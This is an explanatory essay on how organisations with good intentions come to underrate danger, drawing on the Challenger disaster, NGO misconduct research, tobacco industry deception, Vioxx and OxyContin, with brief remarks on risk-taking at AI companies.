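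1. A booster came back with a damaged joint, and the engineers responsible for it treated the damage as a heightened risk.
2. They found a cause that seemed peculiar to that flight, fixed it, and calculated that the joint could tolerate such damage.
3. They classed the joint as an "Acceptable Risk", as the rules required before any launch.
4. Most later flights came back undamaged, which seemed to confirm their analysis.
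5. When damage appeared again, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted. The original design had allowed for none.

Each step was reasonable given the one before it. If the damage had appeared all at once, or on every flight, the engineers would probably have seen a pattern. They were uneasy about how little they understood the joint, but understanding it better would have meant halting flights for a long time, and the shuttle was supposed to earn money by flying often. Following every procedure also reassured them that their conclusions were sound.

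NASA had reviewers whose only job was to find flaws in the engineers' analysis. But the shuttle had 60 million parts, and reviewers could challenge only what the engineers showed them. Vaughan uses the term "structural secrecy" for the way the ordinary division of labour keeps information from people even when nobody is trying to hide it.

On the night before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's boosters, recommended waiting because the forecast was unusually cold. Thirty-four people at three sites discussed the recommendation by telephone. Thiokol's engineers had prepared their charts in a hurry, and NASA's managers found errors in them. Thiokol's staff then left the line to confer, and their managers overruled the engineers. When they rejoined the call, people at the other sites didn't know that the engineers still objected, and the engineers didn't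 know that those people had been expecting the launch to be called off. After the accident, two investigators who weren't engineers used data that NASA and Thiokol already had to plot booster damage against temperature for every previous flight, and the danger of cold was plain.

### Sincere staff or calculating managers?

Vaughan doubts the common view that corporate wrongdoing typically involves managers who know they are trading other people's safety for gain. The usual example of such a trade is the Ford Pinto. In an internal memo, Ford's staff valued a human life at $200,000, compared the cost of deaths with the cost of a safer design, and found the deaths cheaper. Vaughan accepts that such calculation happens, but cites Peter Grabosky's review of 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies, which found careful weighing of costs and benefits in only two.

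Some of the evidence about *Challenger* suggests deliberate calculation more strongly than Vaughan allows. A case study from the Online Ethics Center, which draws on the account of the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly, says that Thiokol's managers reversed the recommendation because they feared the company would lose its place as NASA's only supplier of boosters. *An Accident Rooted in History*, a chapter of the official report, says that NASA's briefings to management played down the growing problems with the joint. The philosopher Robert Allinson, in *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, a hostile review of Vaughan's book, complained that she had reduced a fatal decision to a blip in the routine of administrators following their bureaucratic habits.

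But a manager can fear for a contract and still be sincere. Fear gives him a reason to ask whether he *must* believe the engineers, and errors in their charts give him a reason to answer no. The strongest evidence for sincerity is what the opponents of the launch expected. According to Vaughan, all but one of Thiokol's engineers left the discussion expecting more damage to the boosters but no catastrophe. If even they didn't foresee the deaths, their managers probably weren't knowingly trading lives for a contract. Allinson's complaint is about blame, though, and sincere people can still be negligent, as with Joan.

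The two explanations call for different remedies. Heavier penalties might deter a manager who is weighing lives against money, but they do little to deter someone who sees no danger. Vaughan adds that punishing individuals leaves their successors under the same pressures. In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, *Columbia*, after foam from its fuel tank damaged a wing, and the accident board, on which Vaughan served, reported much the same failings. The repetition counts against blaming the first loss, in 1986, on a few bad managers. It doesn't rule out calculation, though, since new managers under the same pressures might make the same trade-off. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) extends Vaughan's account to the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX and to AI companies.

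### What a mission adds

Vaughan's account does not depend on an organisation having a noble purpose. A tight schedule and a habit of following procedure would also lead a furniture factory to underrate a danger.

Bénabou's model suggests that a mission could encourage denial in two ways. First, he notes that altruism and a shared identity tie people's payoffs together, as a common employer does, and closer ties help denial spread. Second, a mission makes success more valuable. Suppose that pressing on after good news is worth 13 to Joan instead of 10, because she is thinking of the patients the vest would save. She would then gain by denying bad news even if all her colleagues accepted it, and the team could no longer stay realistic. But someone who cares about patients should also find failure worse. If θL also falls from −10 to −13, shared realism becomes possible again. On this model,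 a mission does the most damage when people picture the patients they will save more vividly than the ones they might hurt.

Research on charities offers some evidence. In *The NGO Halo effect*, Isabel de Bruin Cardoso recalls advising the United Nations and various non-governmental organisations (NGOs) on preventing sexual harassment and abuse. The NGOs typically had auditable safeguarding systems, but these often failed to prevent or detect abuse. She came to suspect that staff thought too well of their organisation to use the systems properly. In the "NGO halo effect", as she defines it, staff glorify their NGO's mission, morals or people, and this leads to misconduct in one of three ways. They may excuse a wrong because it serves the mission (moral justification), put the NGO's own morals above everyone else's (moral superiority), or assume that all their colleagues are good people (moral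 naivety).

For *How moral goodness drives unethical behaviour in NGOs* (2024), De Bruin Cardoso, Russell and colleagues interviewed 34 staff and volunteers from NGOs around the world, some of whom called their colleagues "heroes" and "angels". The interviews yielded 151 cases of unethical behaviour. The researchers linked 45 per cent of these to moral naivety, 25 per cent to moral superiority, 22 per cent to moral justification and 8 per cent to none of the three. Moral justification appeared mainly where staff falsified reports, usually to donors, or covered up misconduct to protect the mission. Moral naivety left NGOs without codes of conduct, or with codes that nobody enforced.

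Moral naivety best fits the suspicion about well-meaning builders, because it lowers scrutiny without anyone deciding to do wrong. If everyone at Joan's company joined to save lives, asking a colleague to prove that he tested a capacitor can feel like an insult. People already tend to give someone with a good record the benefit of the doubt, and joining such a company gives everyone a good record from the start.

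The interviews are weak evidence of how much the halo matters. The researchers were looking for it, and a framework that accounts for 92 per cent of cases may be flexible enough to account for almost anything. Interviewees most often mentioned favouritism in hiring, which is not unique to charities. Without similar interviews at ordinary firms, nobody can tell how much of this misconduct the halo caused. De Bruin Cardoso and her co-authors concede that their study cannot show that the halo is the only or main cause.

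In *How the 'NGO Halo' Increases Risk of Unethical Practices*, De Bruin Cardoso, Meyer and Kaptein (2025) later developed a questionnaire to measure the halo. Two surveys, with 804 participants in total, found more unethical behaviour where the halo was stronger, although seeing misconduct might be expected to disillusion people. This correlation doesn't show that the halo causes misconduct, because people who have taken part in misconduct may praise the cause to feel better about it. The surveys also concern unethical behaviour in general, so they don't show that a halo lowers anyone's estimate of a physical danger.

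### Who joins and who leaves

A company can also underrate a danger even when no employee has reasoned badly. Imagine that nine engineers estimate the chance that a product has a dangerous fault. Their estimates are 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14, 16 and 18 per cent, and the average, 10 per cent, is correct. The company offers all nine a job, but only those who put the chance below 9 per cent accept. The four who join have an average estimate of 5 per cent.

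Each of the four then finds that all her new colleagues think the danger is below 9 per cent. Their agreement is not evidence that she is right, because people who disagreed would have stayed away. Bénabou cites a 2005 model by Eric Van den Steen in which managers with a strong vision attract employees who already share it. A company with an inspiring mission may therefore be especially likely to hire people who agree with one another. Departures have the same effect when colleagues who grow worried resign and those who are less worried stay.

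*Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, an essay posted on the online forum LessWrong in November 2025, argues that an AI company could take a risk that every one of its employees opposes. A company that cared only about money would regard the end of the world as no worse than bankruptcy. It would therefore accept a 10 per cent chance of destroying the world to avoid the certain loss of a fifth of its market share. Its employees would not accept that risk, but the essay describes ways their objections could fail to stop the company.

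Selective hiring can lead an organisation to underrate a danger, and so can dissenters' inability to coordinate. If an employee refuses to sign a test report, the company can move her to another job and find someone who will sign, so refusing achieves little unless others refuse too. Managers can also divide up the facts so that no team knows enough to see the danger. Ordinary ways of running a business can have these results without anyone plotting them. The essay presents these mechanisms as possibilities and leaves open whether the overall effect inside real companies is to make them more responsible.

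The *Challenger* discussion shows that something similar can happen. Thiokol's engineers opposed the launch, and people at the other two sites expected it to be called off. It went ahead partly because neither group knew what the other thought. The similarity is limited, though, because Thiokol's managers did come to favour the launch. The claim that dissenters are powerless is also too strong. By the essay's own account, replacing an employee causes delay and usually means settling for someone less skilled. If eleven people had to sign Joan's report and six refused on the same day, her company would have trouble launching at all.

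A commenter on the essay who appears to work at OpenAI supports one of its mechanisms and doubts the others. The commenter guesses that many people who worry about extinction refuse to join the company, and that those who care a lot often leave, largely because of the stress. But the commenter doesn't think that keeping teams apart makes much difference to how worried people are, and says that the company hardly ever fires anyone for caring about extinction. The commenter also says that most of the staff don't take the danger seriously. Another commenter thinks that employees of AI companies often see the danger but believe it would be greater if their own company failed and a less careful one took its place.

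If both comments are right, most staff either see little danger or think their company reduces it, and selection would explain this better than suppressed dissent. Suppressed dissent would be a different kind of failure, because a company whose employees all know the danger but can't stop the launch hasn't underrated it. The comments are one insider's impression of thousands of colleagues, though, and a survey that asked people about the danger before they joined and again when they left would be far better evidence.

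### When shared values help

Shared values can also make people more careful. In 1963 the sociologist Richard Quinney compared pharmacists who saw themselves mainly as professionals with those who saw themselves mainly as businesspeople. Vaughan reports that the second group was more likely to break the rules. Quinney didn't study how the pharmacists made their decisions, and careful people may be more attracted to the professional ideal. Still, a pharmacist's professional norms are mostly about how to do the work, such as checking a dose before handing it over. Someone whose mission is a result, such as saving lives, can persuade herself that a check gets in the way.

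Professional norms can also stop people from speaking up. NASA's engineers had inherited an insistence on rigorous, quantitative proof from the Apollo moon programme. That standard worked against caution on the night before the *Challenger* launch, because Thiokol's engineers had a well-founded worry but lacked the numbers to prove it. The one engineer who feared a catastrophe said nothing during the discussion, out of respect for NASA's norms about who could speak.

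In Bénabou's model, a group can have reason to protect dissent in advance, for example by shielding whistleblowers or appointing a devil's advocate. A habit of denial leaves Joan and her colleagues each worse off by 2.7 on average across good and bad news. They lose by pressing on after bad news, and they enjoy good news less because they can never quite trust it. So before they know what the news will be, they would all vote for such protections. But once bad news has arrived and they have explained it away, they may all prefer dissenters to keep quiet.

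One group at NASA seems to have avoided the drift towards underrating danger. Feynman found that the people who wrote the shuttle's flight software checked each new line of code, then each section, then the whole system. A separate team then tried to break it, testing it as a customer would. Everyone treated an error at that stage as very serious and traced its origin. Only about six such errors had turned up in the programme's history. The programmers worked for the same agency and the same cause as the people in charge of the boosters, so a shared mission doesn't by itself make people careless. Shortly before Feynman wrote his report, managers had suggested cutting back the software tests, arguing that they were no longer necessary so late in the shuttle's history.

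## What did tobacco companies believe about themselves?

Tobacco is a difficult case for the suspicion that good intentions make people underestimate danger. Many cigarette executives knew that smoking caused disease but denied it, so they had not made a mistake that good intentions could explain. Honest mistakes are easier to find in the early 1950s, and later among people who hoped that filters and low-tar cigarettes would make smoking safer.

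### The Frank Statement

On 4 January 1954 a group of cigarette makers, tobacco growers and warehouse owners ran *A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers* (Tobacco Industry Research Committee, 1954) as a full-page advertisement in 448 American newspapers. They were responding to reports of experiments on mice that linked smoking to lung cancer. They accepted a responsibility for people's health that was "paramount to every other consideration in our business". They said they believed their products were "not injurious to health", and that there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer. They also promised to pay for research, with advice from scientists with no stake in the industry.

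Some tobacco executives in the 1950s may have sincerely believed that cigarettes were not harmful. Edwin Jacobs, a lawyer for the industry, said that many of its officials in 1953 expected the charges against cigarettes to be proved false. George Weissman, a vice president of Philip Morris, promised in 1954 that the company would "stop business tomorrow" if it had any thought that it was harming its customers. Although Judge Gladys Kessler found the companies liable for fraud in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2006), she dated the scientific consensus on smoking only to 1964.

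The advertisement reads like the work of people asking whether they *must* believe bad news. The companies argued that lung cancer had many possible causes, that the statistics were doubtful, and that the authorities disagreed. But they had hired a public relations firm, and such a firm would have chosen the same arguments. The appeal ruling in Kessler's case, the D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2009), says that the presidents of five manufacturers met in 1953 to plan a joint response. According to the firm's memorandum, they agreed that none of them would advertise a brand as less likely to "cause you-know-what". The euphemism suggests that they had at least considered that cigarettes might cause cancer.

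The companies' own scientists took the link between smoking and lung cancer seriously. Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, surveyed 78 papers in 1953 and concluded that the clinical studies tended to confirm a link between heavy, prolonged smoking and lung cancer, though he called the animal tests inconclusive. After visiting leading researchers in the United States and Canada, a scientist at British American Tobacco reported in 1958 that all but one of the people he had met believed that smoking caused lung cancer. An executive could honestly have doubted the link in 1954, but to keep doubting it, he would have had to ignore more of what his own staff could tell him each year.

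The industry's research committee made it easier to ignore the evidence that smoking caused cancer. Clarence Cook Little, who chaired its scientific board, testified in 1960 that the committee had done no studies of tobacco smoke because nobody had proved that smoke caused cancer. He wouldn't sponsor animal experiments, which he thought were relevant only to animals, and the committee paid for no epidemiology, though these were the obvious ways to find out. A company that was confident in its product should have wanted these tests, since it would have expected them to clear the product.

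### What executives knew

The United States government sued the industry in 1999. The trial lasted nine months, with 84 live witnesses and almost 14,000 exhibits. Judge Kessler ruled that the companies had schemed for decades to deceive smokers about disease, addiction, nicotine levels, light cigarettes, marketing to the young and secondhand smoke. She also found that they had suppressed research. The D.C. Circuit upheld most of her ruling.

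The best evidence of lying concerns people who contradicted what they had been told. In 1971 Joseph Cullman, the president of Philip Morris, denied on television that cigarettes endangered pregnant women or their babies, though his head of research had given him contrary information two years earlier. The head of public relations at the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobby group, warned its president that they might be found to be making "false or misleading statements to promote the sale of cigarettes".

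The companies' private and public statements about addiction differed just as widely. Brown & Williamson's general counsel wrote in a confidential 1963 memo that the company was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". In 1997 the chief executive of Philip Morris compared cigarettes to Gummi Bears. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* quotes a Tobacco Institute memo that gives a motive for the difference. The memo called addiction "the most potent weapon a prosecuting attorney can have", because the companies couldn't defend smoking as a free choice if smokers were addicted.

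William Farone, a scientist at Philip Morris for eighteen years, testified that he never spoke to a scientist there who denied that smoking caused disease. Executives didn't dispute the evidence with him either, but talked about how the company should respond to it. He is only one witness, and he joined in 1976, so he can't say what anyone believed in 1954. But Kessler found him impressive, and the companies' own memoranda support his account.

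The companies never accepted this account of their state of mind. R.J. Reynolds (2010) asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, arguing that nobody had found that any individual said anything they believed to be false. The Court declined. Cullman's interview is evidence against that argument, but the company was partly right. For most of the executives, Kessler inferred knowledge from their seniority and from what was common knowledge in their companies. The appeal judges thought the inference reasonable, and added that reckless disregard for the truth would be enough for liability. Because the law treats both lying and taking care not to ask as fraud, the ruling doesn't always show which of the two an executive did, though the difference matters for the psychology of risk.

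The record is also incomplete. According to the Justice Department's *Litigation Against Tobacco Companies*, Kessler fined Philip Morris $2.75 million before the trial because eleven of its most senior people had broken an order to preserve documents. Nobody can say what the lost documents contained, but they were more likely to hurt the company's case than help it.

### Filters and low-tar cigarettes

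The people in the industry who come closest to the well-meaning builder are those who tried to make a safer cigarette. Alan Rodgman, another chemist at R.J. Reynolds, wrote in 1956 that a family of compounds in smoke, some known to cause cancer, had to be removed completely or almost completely. Farone said that Philip Morris hired him to help develop a less hazardous product. Both men thought the work was worth doing because they knew the existing product was dangerous.

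Some health experts outside the industry also hoped that smoking could be made safer. *Obsolete tobacco control themes can be hazardous to public health* notes that American health authorities in the 1960s suggested cigars or pipes to people who wouldn't give up tobacco. Ernst Wynder, a leading researcher on lung cancer, told readers of *Life* magazine that the know-how behind the moon landing could help make cigarettes less dangerous. A manager who believed in filters at that time shared this hope with respected experts, but he also stood to make a lot of money. In the 1950s, one unnamed research director imagined being the first to sell a "cancer-free cigarette" and what that would do to the competition.

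The hope failed because smokers adjust how they smoke to get the nicotine they want. The D.C. Circuit describes them taking more puffs, inhaling more deeply, or covering the filter holes that dilute the smoke with air. The machine that companies used to measure tar did not make these adjustments.

Suppose, to use invented figures, that the machine draws 15 milligrams of tar and 1 of nicotine from an ordinary cigarette, and 10 of tar and 0.7 of nicotine from a light one. To get her usual 20 milligrams of nicotine a day from the light brand, a smoker would have to draw as much smoke as the machine gets from about 29 cigarettes. Her tar would fall from 300 milligrams to about 286, a cut of about 5 per cent, compared with 33 per cent per cigarette on the machine.

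Not all smokers compensate fully, but the industry knew that most did to some extent. A 1978 British American Tobacco memorandum reported that "a majority of habitual smokers" compensated, and Kessler found that the companies understood by the late 1960s or early 1970s that low-tar brands were unlikely to benefit health. The products may even have done harm. In 2014 the US Surgeon General concluded that changes in cigarettes since the 1950s had raised smokers' risk of adenocarcinoma, a common type of lung cancer.

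Meanwhile the companies kept selling these brands as "health reassurance". Farone testified that his supervisors tried to stop anyone at Philip Morris from publicly acknowledging compensation. The industry spent billions designing and marketing the cigarettes but did almost no research on whether they made anyone healthier. Kessler sided with the companies on one point, finding that the government had failed to prove they deliberately held back feasible designs for less hazardous cigarettes. So the scientists may have been sincere about their work while others misused it.

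### Passive smoking and friendly reviewers

The companies had more room for honest doubt about secondhand smoke, which is far more dilute than what a smoker inhales. Kessler found that there was no scientific consensus about its harms until 1986. But in 1980, a Philip Morris scientist reviewed a paper on damage to non-smokers' airways and found "little to criticize". When a 1981 study linked secondhand smoke to lung cancer, the Tobacco Institute ran advertisements saying the study contained a statistical error. The industry's own consultants said the Institute knew there was no such error.

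Reason, a libertarian magazine, objected that none of this shows executives privately conceded that secondhand smoke causes lung cancer or heart disease. The objection is fair for the airway paper, which concerned a different harm. It is a weaker defence of the advertisements, because inventing a flaw in a study is lying about the study, whatever one thinks of its conclusion. Internal documents also show that the companies worried their own research might give unfavourable results, and they set up a joint centre to fund such research so that it would appear independent.

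*Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) examined 106 reviews published between 1980 and 1995.

| Authors | Reviews | Concluded that passive smoking is not harmful |
|---|---|---|
| With ties to the tobacco industry | 31 | 29 (94%) |
| Without such ties | 75 | 10 (13%) |

The BMJ news item *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* reported that authors with industry ties were 88 times more likely to find no harm. That figure is an odds ratio, adjusted for other features of the reviews; in percentage terms, they were about seven times as likely. Three-quarters of the articles didn't disclose who had paid for them, so most readers couldn't have taken that funding into account.

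The companies could have produced the same table without changing anyone's mind, by hiring experts who already doubted the harm. Suppose there were 300 experts and 13 per cent of them doubted the harm before anyone paid them. That makes 39 doubters, enough to write all 31 of the industry's reviews. If the companies hired only from that group, every review might have been sincere.

Such doubters did exist. In Quillette's *Dogmatism, Data, and Public Health* (2023), an epidemiologist recalls asking people whether their spouses smoked in the bedroom and finding no clear association between passive smoking and lung cancer. He drew no conclusion, because he had few cases and expected any effect to be small, but he grew sceptical of how others interpreted weak studies. This is his own account, given decades later.

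There is also evidence that the industry chose researchers who already leaned its way, since it funded "special projects" to produce favourable results and witnesses for its lawsuits. But money can also sway people who start out neutral, as it did the participants who played auditors in Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman's experiment. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to know what the same authors thought before their first grant. Company-sponsored drug trials present the same difficulty. Either process would fill the journals with reassuring reviews, so the distinction doesn't matter to someone deciding whether to smoke near a child.

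### What the companies told their own staff

Selection and self-persuasion may also have shaped what employees believed. *Tobacco or Healthy Children* argues that decent people with a "blind spot" can run an unethical industry. In its view, staff see a thriving business that treats its workers well and helps the community, much as a food company might. This is plausible, but the article also notes that there has been little research on tobacco employees.

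Philip Morris's internal documents suggest that its managers had trouble finding a good purpose for the company. In the early 1990s they seriously discussed leaving the tobacco business, then decided to improve the company's image instead. *The Big Why* (McDaniel and Malone, 2012) recounts how executives tried, around 2000, to identify what the company contributed to society. They struggled, considered apologising for the past, and ended up equating social value with returns to shareholders. People who had long believed that their work did good would presumably have had an answer ready. The company also ran a "societal alignment" campaign, meant to bring it into line with public expectations, and seems to have had trouble convincing its own employees that this was authentic.

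Philip Morris also had mixed motives for helping smokers quit. McDaniel, Lown and Malone (2017), in *It doesn't seem to make sense for a company that sells cigarettes*, studied company documents from 1998 to 2005 and traced its first quitting programmes for young smokers to worries about regulation. The staff who ran them may still have wanted people to quit. Documents written for managers are better evidence of why a company approved a programme than of what its staff felt.

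### Smoke-free products

Philip Morris International, which separated from the American company in 2008, now says it wants to replace cigarettes with products that don't burn tobacco, such as heated tobacco sticks and nicotine pouches, but cigarettes still brought in most of its revenue in 2024. In *Identifying misleading corporate narratives*, Fitzpatrick, Bertscher and Gilmore (2022) analysed 170 of the company's communications after a leaked strategy document had listed "normalization" as a priority. They interpret the communications as an attempt to rehabilitate the company's image. *Tobacco industry messaging around harm* likewise treats the industry's talk of harm reduction as a successor to "light" and "low tar" claims.

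This time the claim has better support. In 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration let the company tell customers that switching completely to its IQOS heating device reduces their exposure to harmful chemicals, but not that it reduces their risk of disease. In a 2022 review for Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, Harry Tattan-Birch and colleagues found that heated tobacco users had lower exposure than smokers, but probably higher exposure than people who gave up tobacco. Tobacco companies had paid for all eleven randomised trials in the review. The trials typically followed people for about three months, and none tested whether the products help people quit smoking.

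The evidence is still better than it ever was for light cigarettes, because researchers measured toxic substances in people's bodies instead of relying on a smoking machine. Such a test would detect people who compensate for a weak product. People who use the device and keep smoking may gain little, and nobody yet has decades of data on cancer. The products' chemistry doesn't depend on whether the executives who promote them are sincere, cynical or both.

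### Belief, ignorance and lies

| State of mind | Where it fits best | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere belief | Denials around 1954; early hopes for filters; some doubts about passive smoking | Moderate for scientists, weak for executives, whose public statements are poor evidence of what they thought |
| Wilful ignorance | A research committee that avoided testing smoke; the lack of studies on whether low-tar brands helped | Fairly strong for the companies' conduct, weaker for any one person's motive |
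| Lying | Denials of disease and addiction from the 1960s on; silence about compensation | Strong, with direct evidence against some individuals and inference for most |

One person could have passed through all three. A manager who honestly doubted the mouse experiments in 1954 had good reason not to ask Teague what he had found. By the time he could no longer avoid the answer, the manager would have had ten years of public denials to defend.

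## How did good purposes affect the handling of risk in pharmaceuticals?

Drug makers have better reason than cigarette makers to think well of themselves, because many of their products save lives. Vioxx and OxyContin, the drugs behind two of the industry's worst scandals, both met a real medical need. At both companies, some people had honest reasons to think the drug was safer than it was. Others made public claims that they privately doubted or that the company's own research contradicted. Both the profit motive and the good purpose favored selling the drugs, so it is hard to tell how much the purpose affected the handling of risk.

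### Gifts for tired doctors

The closest experiment concerns doctors, who often accept gifts from drug companies. In *Because I'm Worth It*, Sah and Loewenstein (2010) tested whether doctors would be more willing to accept gifts after thinking about what they had given up for their profession. The researchers surveyed 301 American residents (doctors still training in a speciality) and told them the survey was about values and quality of life.

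A computer randomly assigned the residents to three groups. The control group went straight to questions about which dealings with industry were acceptable, from attending company-sponsored courses to taking gifts for personal use. A second group first answered questions about their working hours, sleep, pay and debts. A third group did the same, then said whether they agreed with the excuse that stagnant salaries and rising debt justify accepting gifts from drug companies.

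| Group | Residents | Found gifts acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 60 | 21.7% |
| Reminded of sacrifices | 120 | 47.5% |
| Reminded and given the excuse | 121 | 60.3% |

The control group was small, so the true effect of the reminders could be anywhere from about 12 to 40 percentage points. Even 12 points would be a large effect from a few questions about sleep and debt.

Most of the residents rejected the excuse, but it still seems to have affected them, because those who disagreed with it shifted the most toward approving of gifts. Those who agreed with it approved of gifts in all three groups, so their approval had less room to rise. Joan might likewise reject the idea that recalling the chargers entitled her to leniency, yet still be more lenient with herself. The excuse's wording may explain part of the result. It began with "Some physicians believe", which may have led residents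 to think that their colleagues saw nothing wrong with gifts.

Making sacrifices is also not quite the same as doing good deeds. The residents may have felt that they were owed something, which resembles moral credits, but credits alone wouldn't explain why they called gifts more acceptable. Sah and Loewenstein also measured only what residents said, and didn't offer them industry gifts. Their result doesn't show that feeling deserving would make a company's scientist misjudge how often a drug causes heart attacks.

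### Vioxx and the naproxen explanation

Merck began selling Vioxx, a painkiller for arthritis, in 1999. Older painkillers such as naproxen can cause fatal stomach bleeding because they block both COX-2, an enzyme involved in inflammation, and COX-1, an enzyme that helps protect the stomach. Vioxx blocked mainly COX-2. Merck also had a good record. It had been giving away a drug for river blindness since 1987 and had never had to recall a drug in the United States, according to Berman's *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration* (2021), which is otherwise harshly critical of the company.

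In a trial called VIGOR, 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis took either Vioxx or naproxen. Vioxx halved the rate of serious stomach problems. But 20 patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 4 on naproxen. Merck said that naproxen had protected patients' hearts, much as low-dose aspirin does, which would mean that 20 was the normal number and 4 was unusually low.

VIGOR could not settle this because none of its patients took a placebo, but its figures did offer a clue. If Vioxx was harmless, naproxen must have prevented 16 of 20 heart attacks, or 80 per cent. In the trials Berman cites, aspirin prevented about 30 per cent. If naproxen worked as well as aspirin, the 4 heart attacks on naproxen would imply about 6 among patients taking neither drug, still far fewer than the 20 on Vioxx.

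These are small numbers, so chance could account for some of the gap. *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005) reports that heart attacks were 5 times as common on Vioxx as on naproxen, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.68 to 20.13. Even at the bottom of that range, Vioxx could be harmless only if naproxen had prevented about 40 per cent of heart attacks.

Readers of the published trial could not have worked this out. The paper gave percentages instead of the number of heart attacks, and it left out three of the 20. With only 17, the lower end of the interval falls to 1.39, and naproxen would need to have prevented only 28 per cent of heart attacks. An effect the size of aspirin's would be just about large enough to explain this. Curfman and colleagues, who edited the journal that published the trial, found that at least two of its authors had known about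 the three heart attacks more than four months before publication. The authors replied that the three heart attacks happened after a cut-off date set in advance, but they had kept counting stomach problems for another month.

A trial comparing either Vioxx or naproxen with a placebo would have tested the explanation. Merck discussed a study of heart safety in 2000, but according to company documents quoted by Berman, it saw no "compelling marketing need" for one and worried about the message it would send. This looks like wilful ignorance, although a large trial would have been expensive.

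In its *FDA Advisory Committee Background Information* (2005), a submission to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Merck cited early results from placebo-controlled trials in Alzheimer's patients as evidence that Vioxx did not cause clots. In 2008, however, Psaty and Kronmal reported that more patients in those trials had died on Vioxx than on placebo, and that Merck's own analyses had shown this by April 2001.

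The answer eventually came from a trial designed to test whether Vioxx prevented growths in the colon. Patients on Vioxx had about twice as many heart attacks, strokes and other clotting problems as patients on a placebo. Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004, four and a half years after VIGOR ended.

### What Merck's scientists believed

The reasoning behind the naproxen explanation predated VIGOR, so Merck did not simply invent it to get out of trouble. In 1997, Merck executive Briggs Morrison warned in an e-mail that if patients couldn't take aspirin, the company would "get more thrombotic events and kill the drug". His reason was that Vioxx doesn't block COX-1, which helps blood to clot. Berman treats the e-mail as early knowledge of a danger, but someone who thought Vioxx was harmless and its rivals protective would have predicted the same thing.

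The explanation also had some support outside the company. According to the newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills, the FDA's reviewer agreed in 2001 that the explanation couldn't be ruled out, but found several reasons to doubt that it was complete. One was that naproxen's effect on clotting soon wears off, while aspirin's effect on each blood platelet is permanent.

Merck's senior scientists shared these doubts. In March 2000 Edward Scolnick, the head of research, wrote to colleagues that the heart problems were "clearly there" and came from the way the drug worked. In January 2001 he told the chief executive that nobody could prove that naproxen accounted for all the difference. That August, Morrison called the company's handling of its data "wishful thinking, not a critical interpretation". Merck nevertheless issued a press release confirming the drug's "favorable cardiovascular safety profile".

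Merck argued in court that its officials were convinced Vioxx was safe. California Healthline's *Merck Considered Reformulation of Vioxx To Address Safety Risks* describes a memo about a version of the drug that would cause less clotting. The memo undermines Merck's defence because it shows that someone thought the clotting risk might be real, though a careful company might also prepare for a danger it considered unlikely.

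An exchange at Merck about a 73-year-old woman who died during a Vioxx trial is harder to defend. According to California Healthline's *Merck Officials Reportedly Ignored Conclusion About Death in Vioxx Trial*, a senior scientist concluded that the drug had probably killed her, and a colleague asked for a different conclusion "so that we don't raise concerns". Merck later reported the cause of death as unknown. In 2007, it settled most Vioxx lawsuits for $4.85 billion without admitting fault.

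Merck's scientists could sincerely believe that naproxen explained part of the result, but Merck deceived doctors and patients by telling them the matter was settled. Someone might still try to justify selling the drug by its benefits. In the VIGOR trial, about 20 fewer patients on Vioxx than on naproxen had a bleeding or perforated stomach or a similar emergency, but 16 more had heart attacks. A patient with a weak stomach and a healthy heart might have accepted that trade-off, but she could do so only if she knew about it.

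None of these documents shows that Merck's staff interpreted the heart data in Vioxx's favor because they were proud of the company's record or of saving patients from stomach bleeds. Commercial pressure may also have influenced them, since Merck was competing with Pfizer, which sold a similar drug, and Vioxx was earning more than $2.5 billion a year.

### OxyContin and the relief of pain

By the 1990s many pain specialists thought that doctors were too afraid of addiction and were leaving patients, including people dying of cancer, in needless agony. Purdue Pharma, a company owned by members of the Sackler family, said it wanted to change this. In 1996 it launched OxyContin, which releases the opioid oxycodone slowly over about twelve hours, and promoted it for cancer pain and for common long-term complaints such as back pain.

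Purdue trained its sales staff to say that fewer than 1 per cent of patients became addicted. Advocates of opioids often supported such figures with a one-paragraph letter that Porter and Jick published in 1980. The letter reported that, among 11,882 hospital patients who had received at least one narcotic, only four with no history of addiction had become addicted. That rate, 0.03 per cent, is very weak evidence of the risk to people who take opioids at home for months. A 2015 review by Vowles and colleagues put the rate of addiction among patients with chronic pain at 8 to 12 per cent.

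A sales representative in 1996 could have believed the low figure, since respected specialists did. The FDA had also approved a label with the claim that slow absorption "is believed to reduce" the risk of abuse, although Purdue had no studies showing this. The belief became much harder to hold after people began crushing the tablets to get the whole dose at once.

The evidence of deceit is strongest where Purdue knew something that doctors didn't. Its sales staff told some doctors that the oxycodone was hard to extract for injection, although the company's own study had found that an abuser could extract about two-thirds of it. In e-mails from 1997, executives discussed many doctors' mistaken belief that oxycodone was weaker than morphine, and chose not to correct it because it was helping sales. The goal of relieving pain was no reason to leave doctors misinformed about the strength of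 a drug they were prescribing.

In 2007 the Purdue Frederick Company, an affiliate of Purdue Pharma, pleaded guilty to a felony, admitting that some supervisors and employees had promoted OxyContin as less addictive and less open to abuse than other painkillers, "with the intent to defraud or mislead". Three executives pleaded guilty to a lesser offence, for which prosecutors didn't have to prove that they knew what their staff were saying. The company and the executives paid more than $600 million in total. The pleas therefore establish that some people at Purdue lied, but not what the three executives believed.

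Purdue Pharma itself pleaded guilty to three felonies in November 2020, for conduct between 2007 and 2017. It had told the Drug Enforcement Administration that it had an effective programme against illegal diversion of its drugs, while still marketing opioids to more than 100 doctors and other prescribers it had good reason to suspect of diversion. It had also paid doctors and an electronic-records company to encourage prescriptions. This conduct began in 2007, the year of the first plea, so nobody could blame it on the optimistic science of the 1990s.

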